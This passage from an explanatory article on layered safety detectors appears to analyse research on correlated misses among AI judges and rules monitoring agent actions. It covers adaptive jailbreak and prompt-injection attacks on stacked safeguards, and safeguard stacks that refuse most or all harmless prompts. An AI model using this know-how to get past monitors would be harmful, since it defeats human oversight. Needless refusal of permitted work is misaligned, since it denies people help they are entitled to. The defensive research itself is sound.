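GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 threats, while the other judges each did so for 2 to 17. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of threats if "review" counts as a catch, which makes it by far the most accurate judge, but it missed an ordinary 9.8% if "review" counts as a miss.

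Yang lists five conclusions as reversing with this choice, though some changed more in size than in direction. The lenient count favored GPT-5.5 each time. For instance, the number of threats that GPT-5.5 caught and the three Claude judges missed fell from 21 in the lenient count to 13 in the strict one, because the other eight were requests for review.

The comparison between rules and judges also depends on which count is used. In the lenient count, all four judges together missed five threats, fewer than the rules combined with any one Claude judge. A team can use the lenient count if it has people to answer every request. If nobody answers and the software lets the action run, only the strict count is relevant.

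### How far the result can be trusted

Yang found no clear overlap between the threats missed by the rules and those missed by any judge, but this does not prove independence. Yang therefore set a stricter test, which a pair of rules and judge passes if the odds that the rules miss a threat differ by less than a factor of two between threats the judge misses and threats it catches. No pair passed after Yang corrected for running several tests. Three of the four pairs had too little data to pass the main version of the test even if the detectors were independent.

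A looser test required only that the correlation between misses be below 0.30. All four pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose misses clearly overlapped in Yang's other tests. Yang had decided in advance that such a result would disqualify the test.

The separation between rules and judges is also clear only when Yang pools the three test sets. On each set alone, pairs that mixed rules and judges scored higher than pairs of judges, but the margins of error mostly overlapped.

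Another team's data gave a weaker result. Yang ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from a public collection, RedCode-Exec. In the strict count, the rules missed 77% of them and the judges 60% to 73%. To compare pairs with different minimum scores, Yang rescaled the scores so that 0 means the greatest possible overlap and 1 means independence:

| Pairs | Yang's test sets | RedCode-Exec |
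|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 0.86 to 1.10 | 0.43 to 0.49 |
| Two judges | 0.08 to 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with one another, but only by about half the distance to independence. Difficulty may explain much of the change, because when Yang compared scripts of similar difficulty, two of the three rule-judge pairs no longer showed a clear overlap.

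The pattern held when the model versions changed. During the main collection, an older version of Opus answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang had sent to the newest one. Yang then repeated the test with fixed versions of all three Claude judges. Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21 in the lenient count, while its false alarms on the 379 harmless actions rose from 4 to 76. Even so, pairs of judges scored 1.20 to 1.37 in the strict count, and pairs of rules and judges scored 1.88 to 2.18. One judge's error rates can therefore change a lot between versions while the overlap stays similar.

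Yang is the sole author of the study, a preprint, and also wrote the reports that introduced the rules and the test sets. Yang has published the verdicts and the analysis scripts, so other researchers can check the calculations. Two of the three test sets were already public, but the one on cloud services, identity systems and build pipelines is available only on request. Yang also lists seven conclusions that failed further checks, including the claim that the rules and the judges are independent.

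### Choosing the next detector

For a stack using the any-fires rule, these results suggest choosing the next detector by how it works and how well it handles the expected threats, then counting the threats only it catches.

A stack of LLM judges would probably gain more from pattern rules than from another judge, if the rules cover the kinds of action the agent takes. Yang compared only pattern rules and general chat models, so it is unclear how other detectors would compare. Anthropic's probe ranked exchanges differently from its large text classifier, which suggests that a detector can also help by reading different data.

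To make the count, the designer runs the current stack on labelled threats, keeps the ones it misses, and runs each candidate on those. This takes many threats, because if the stack misses 3% of them, 1,000 labelled threats leave only about 30 for comparing the candidates. On one of Yang's test sets, with 129 threats, no judge missed a threat that the rules also missed, but the true rate of such joint misses could still be nearly 3%.

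The designer should make the same count for harmless inputs. The rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised false alarms on 17 of 246 harmless actions, and six of those actions were the same for both. A stack with both would wrongly stop 28 actions, 11 more than the rules alone.

The designer should repeat both counts whenever a model version changes or another detector is added to the stack. A candidate that caught 28 missed threats may catch far fewer once the stack includes a similar detector.

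## What happens to a stack when an attacker adapts to it?

A count of joint misses covers only the labelled threats in the test. Attackers can use threats that aren't in the test, and they benefit from finding an input that every detector in the stack misses.

Suppose the registry's three detectors fail independently, so that only one malicious package in 4,000 gets past all three. If an attacker submits 4,000 versions of a package, and each is as likely to get through as a random malicious package, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. An attacker who learns from each rejection may need far fewer tries. Once a version gets through, the attacker can send it again, and detectors that always give the same verdict on the same input will miss it every time.

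### Attackers choose the mix of threats

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probability applies to attacks because the owner of a system doesn't know when the next attack will come or what it will look like. Some security engineers disagree because attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that "deliberate" describes how an attack comes about, not what the owner knows. They compare attacks to software bugs, which cause the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, though nobody knows when that will next happen.

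Their formula for the joint miss rate of two detectors averages over all possible attacks:

joint = Σ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the next attack is x, and θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the probabilities that detectors A and B miss it. This is the covariance formula from the theory of independent failure, written as a sum. In security, attackers control P(x), so they can raise the joint miss rate by using the attacks that both detectors tend to miss, even if the detectors don't change.

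In the earlier example of varying difficulty, each detector misses 2% of ordinary threats and 82% of a hard tenth. An attacker who uses only hard threats changes the joint miss rates as follows:

| Detectors | Joint miss rate if independent | With a tenth of threats hard | With only hard threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.4% | 14% |

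More detectors still help, but three of them now miss over half of the attacks instead of one in 1,000.

Attackers gain less by adapting when the detectors have opposite weaknesses. In another earlier example, method A misses 2% of threats in code and 18% of threats in prose, and method B does the reverse. A pair of detectors using method A misses 1.6% of threats when they are split evenly between code and prose, and an attacker can double that to 3.2% by sending only prose. A pair with one detector of each method misses 0.36% of threats of either type, so the attacker gains nothing by switching between code and prose.

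In what Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity", a designer chooses each layer to be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. This requires knowing each detector's miss rate for each type of attack. The worst miss rate matters more than the average, because an attacker who knew that SkillsMetric caught none of the test skills that damage the user's files would send only skills of that kind.

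### Counting the attacker's effort

Whether a second layer helps also depends on how much extra work it makes for the attacker. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, a system that keeps working as long as one server does. Breaking into all 13 takes about 13 times the effort of breaking into one if the attacker has to guess a separate password for each, but hardly more effort if they all share the same hidden flaw.

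Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, calculate the effort an attacker needs to take over a motor controller that sends encrypted messages over three channels and takes a majority vote. To control the motor, the attacker has to forge messages on two channels. This requires guessing only one key if the channels share it, but two if each channel has its own.

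Their formula implies that adding a second key multiplies the number of guesses an attacker needs by about 141 for a 0.01% chance of success, but only by two for certain success. A second layer therefore deters an attacker who would settle for a small chance much more than one with the resources to keep going.

This calculation is sound because the designer picks the keys at random and independently. Nobody can assign blind spots to detectors that way, and Gashi and colleagues warn that unjustified assumptions of independence are the weak point of many such analyses.

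Defences that did well in initial tests have often failed against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of them. Defences run in stages can fail too. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) report in *STACK* that they defeated a safeguard pipeline one stage at a time.

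Stacking can still make attacks harder. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public challenge in which 839 participants tried to make an email assistant send a message without permission. They knew which defences they faced, but combining the defences still reduced their success significantly. Attacks that the defences detected worked on the assistant itself more often than attacks they missed. Disguising an attack well enough to pass a detector may therefore make it less effective against the model.

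### Three questions about a stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured what adaptation does to a stack of seven safeguards around a language model:

- The likelihood filter flags text that the protected model finds improbable.
- The token statistic looks for unusual tokens without using a model.
- The guard model is a classifier with 8 billion parameters that reads prompts and answers.
- Two probes read the protected model's activations, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer.
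- The refusal prompt is an added instruction that makes the model readier to refuse.
- The copy vote runs the model on several slightly altered copies of a prompt and returns an answer from the majority, whether that is to refuse or to comply.

The test of this stack used 100 harmful requests, three times each, with automated attacks that adapt to the safeguard. The results below are for Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, unless the second model, Llama 2, is named. Another language model judged whether each attack succeeded.

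The study separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

1. Are the same requests vulnerable behind each safeguard, when the attacker adapts to each one separately?
2. Do two safeguards fail on the same input?
3. What gets through the assembled stack, when the attacker adapts to all of it?

Suppose an attacker gets a request answered behind safeguard A with one prompt and behind safeguard B with another, but each safeguard would block the prompt that got past the other. The request is vulnerable behind each safeguard alone, but it is vulnerable behind the two together only if the attacker finds a third prompt that passes both. The separate tests of A and B don't include that prompt.

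The refusal prompt and the copy vote change what later safeguards read, which can also make the assembled stack behave differently. The earlier formula for two detectors therefore applies only to the second question.

### A safeguard's strength depends on the attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran two kinds of adaptive attack on each safeguard separately. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

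| Safeguard | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Token statistic | 74% | 24% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Copy vote | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The guard model is the only safeguard that helps much against the first attack. Against the second, it lets through 19%, about six times as many as before. The second attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts per request, which probably explains why it did worse against everything else. But trying fewer prompts can't explain why it did better against the guard model.

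Alotaibi and Ahmed say the guard model is still useful because 81% of the second attack's attempts failed against it. That is weak evidence, since 78% failed with no safeguard. The refusal prompt, which did nothing against the first attack, did best against the second. A designer who tested only one attack could easily keep one of these safeguards and discard the other.

The likelihood filter is a more extreme case. It blocked all 100 prompts in a fixed attack and none of the 100 in the first adaptive attack. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests and none after adaptation. Its AUC on the plain requests was 0.93, so it would have looked like a good detector in a conventional test.

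### Are the same requests vulnerable?

Alotaibi and Ahmed correlated the outcomes for each pair of safeguards. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, which looks like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

They then ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard in place. Any two runs also tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.620. Only five of the 15 pairs exceeded that figure, and none by more than 0.026. This excess means little, because the three correlations between undefended runs differed by as much as 0.094. The guard model's correlations were close to zero, but only because so few attacks got past it.

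Much of the association arises because the unprotected model answers some harmful requests much more readily than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for this, the average correlation across the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The drop was 48% under the second attack and 34% on Llama 2. Eckhardt and Lee described the same mechanism, varying difficulty, for software.

The safeguards' failures can still be correlated. If an attack succeeds on 74% of requests behind each of two safeguards, 55% of requests would be vulnerable behind both if the failures were independent, compared with 66% if their correlation were 0.585. The study found no evidence that any pair shares a weakness beyond what repeated attacks on the bare model already have in common, but its margins of error are wide enough that it could have missed a moderate one.

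The comparison with undefended runs also requires repeating those runs several times. With two undefended runs on Llama 2, the correlation between the runs was 0.504, and no pair of safeguards had a higher correlation. Adding a third run lowered the average correlation between runs to 0.304, and eight pairs of safeguards then exceeded that average.

### Do safeguards fail on the same input?

For the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from the attacks on all seven safeguards and on the bare model, and gave every prompt to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of them. Both passed on the model's own answers, which gave them a correlation of 1, apparently the worst possible overlap. The token statistic and the middle probe did almost the same, blocking 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786.

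Two safeguards can be correlated because their thresholds are too high for the attack, rather than because they share a blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend testing the unprotected model on the same prompts to tell which is the cause.

A safeguard's usefulness depends on whether it blocks prompts that would otherwise have worked, not just on how many it blocks. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so outcomes were barely different from the unprotected model's. The token statistic blocked only 295, but many of them would have worked. These results come from a single repeat, so it is unclear how much they would vary.

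### What gets through the assembled stack?

A designer who has tested each safeguard separately could estimate the stack's weakness by counting the requests that were vulnerable behind every one of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with direct attacks on the assembled safeguards:

| Safeguards in the stack | Estimate from separate tests | Measured | Strongest safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
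| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token statistic and copy vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

In every row without the guard model, more attacks got through than estimated. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six safeguards together improved on the best single one by 7 points, compared with an estimated 17.

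Multiplying the separate rates would have been much more misleading. For the six safeguards, the product is 14%, about a quarter of the measured 57%. With the guard model included, the product is 0.4%, but 7 of 300 attempts (2.3%) got through the full stack.

The estimate makes the stack look safer than the measurement does, a gap that Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between safeguards. Chance may explain much of it, because the estimate counts a request as safe if the attack happened to fail in any one of the separate tests, even if it would have succeeded on another try. Two attacks on the bare model, each succeeding on 74% of requests with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67%. That is a gap of 7 points without any safeguards, and the gaps for the four pairs are 7 to 9 points.

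### The price in false refusals

Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave the stack 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful requests. They counted a false refusal whenever a safeguard blocked a prompt or the model declined to answer it. The unprotected model refused 8%. With a single safeguard, the rate ranged from 8% to 39%.

The assembled stack had a refusal rate of 83%, compared with the 60% expected if it refused only what at least one safeguard refuses when used alone. It refused 23 harmless prompts that no single safeguard had refused. Chance is a less likely explanation here because all three repeats gave the same result. The refusal prompt and the copy vote both change how the model generates its answer, and together they apparently cause refusals that neither causes alone.

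Alone, the guard model let through 3% of the first attack's attempts and refused 26% of the harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards reduced the share of attacks let through to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and raised the share of harmless prompts refused to 83%. Some of the six might be more useful against the second attack, but the measurements of the full stack cover only the first.

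On Llama 2, none of 300 attack attempts got through the full stack, but the stack also refused all 500 harmless prompts. These prompts came from two collections, one of harmless counterparts to harmful prompts and one designed to provoke needless refusals. Without the stack, Llama 2 already refused half of the first collection and 88% of the second.

These false-refusal rates would probably all be much lower on ordinary traffic, because most users' prompts don't resemble harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds so that each safeguard that had one flagged about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At its threshold, the middle probe flagged 26% of the harmless counterparts.

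### Small models and a noisy grader

Both protected models date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters. The attacks were single prompts, so the study doesn't cover long conversations or agents. A production stack around a current model could behave quite differently.

The grading is another weakness. When the grading model judged the same answer twice, it gave a different verdict on the attack's success in 4.7% of cases. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, most of them from successful attacks, so a second model graded those. One of the researchers then labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the models' verdicts, and counted 494 as successful attacks. The models had counted 402, so the reported success rates may be somewhat too low.

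Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 74% and 3% for the guard model. They matter more for small differences in correlation, but the main conclusion still held. With the human labels, the correlation between undefended runs fell from 0.620 to 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs had a higher correlation.

The method works only when attacks sometimes succeed, so it is least informative about the strongest stacks. On Llama 2, the first attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests even without safeguards, which made the correlations unstable.

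### Testing the stack that will run

A designer should have attackers target the assembled stack, as Anthropic does in its bounty programme, and use more than one kind of attack. Testing each safeguard separately is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and can reveal a safeguard that does nothing. The designer should also measure false refusals on the assembled stack, using both ordinary traffic and harmless prompts that look suspicious.

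The result applies to the version of the stack that was tested. A new threshold or a different order of safeguards can change what the later ones receive, so the designer has to repeat the test after such changes. A change of model can be easy to overlook. In Yang's study of agent actions, an older version of Opus answered 50 of the batches, and in 36 of those the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call. An operator who doesn't record that name may not know to repeat the test.

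A safety claim shouldn't rest on multiplying the detectors' miss rates together, even if the detectors failed independently on a fixed test set. Yang's pairs of rules and judges scored close to two equivalent layers, but Yang warns against treating that score as protection from an attacker who looks for actions that both miss.

Even an adaptive test on the whole stack gives only a lower limit on what attackers can achieve. Alotaibi and Ahmed first measured a 15% attack success rate on Llama 2 without safeguards. Prompts from their attack on the copy vote then succeeded on 42% of requests against the same unprotected model, so it was more vulnerable than the first test had shown. They therefore report the 300 failed attempts on the full Llama 2 stack as no successful attack found within the search budget, not as a success rate of zero.
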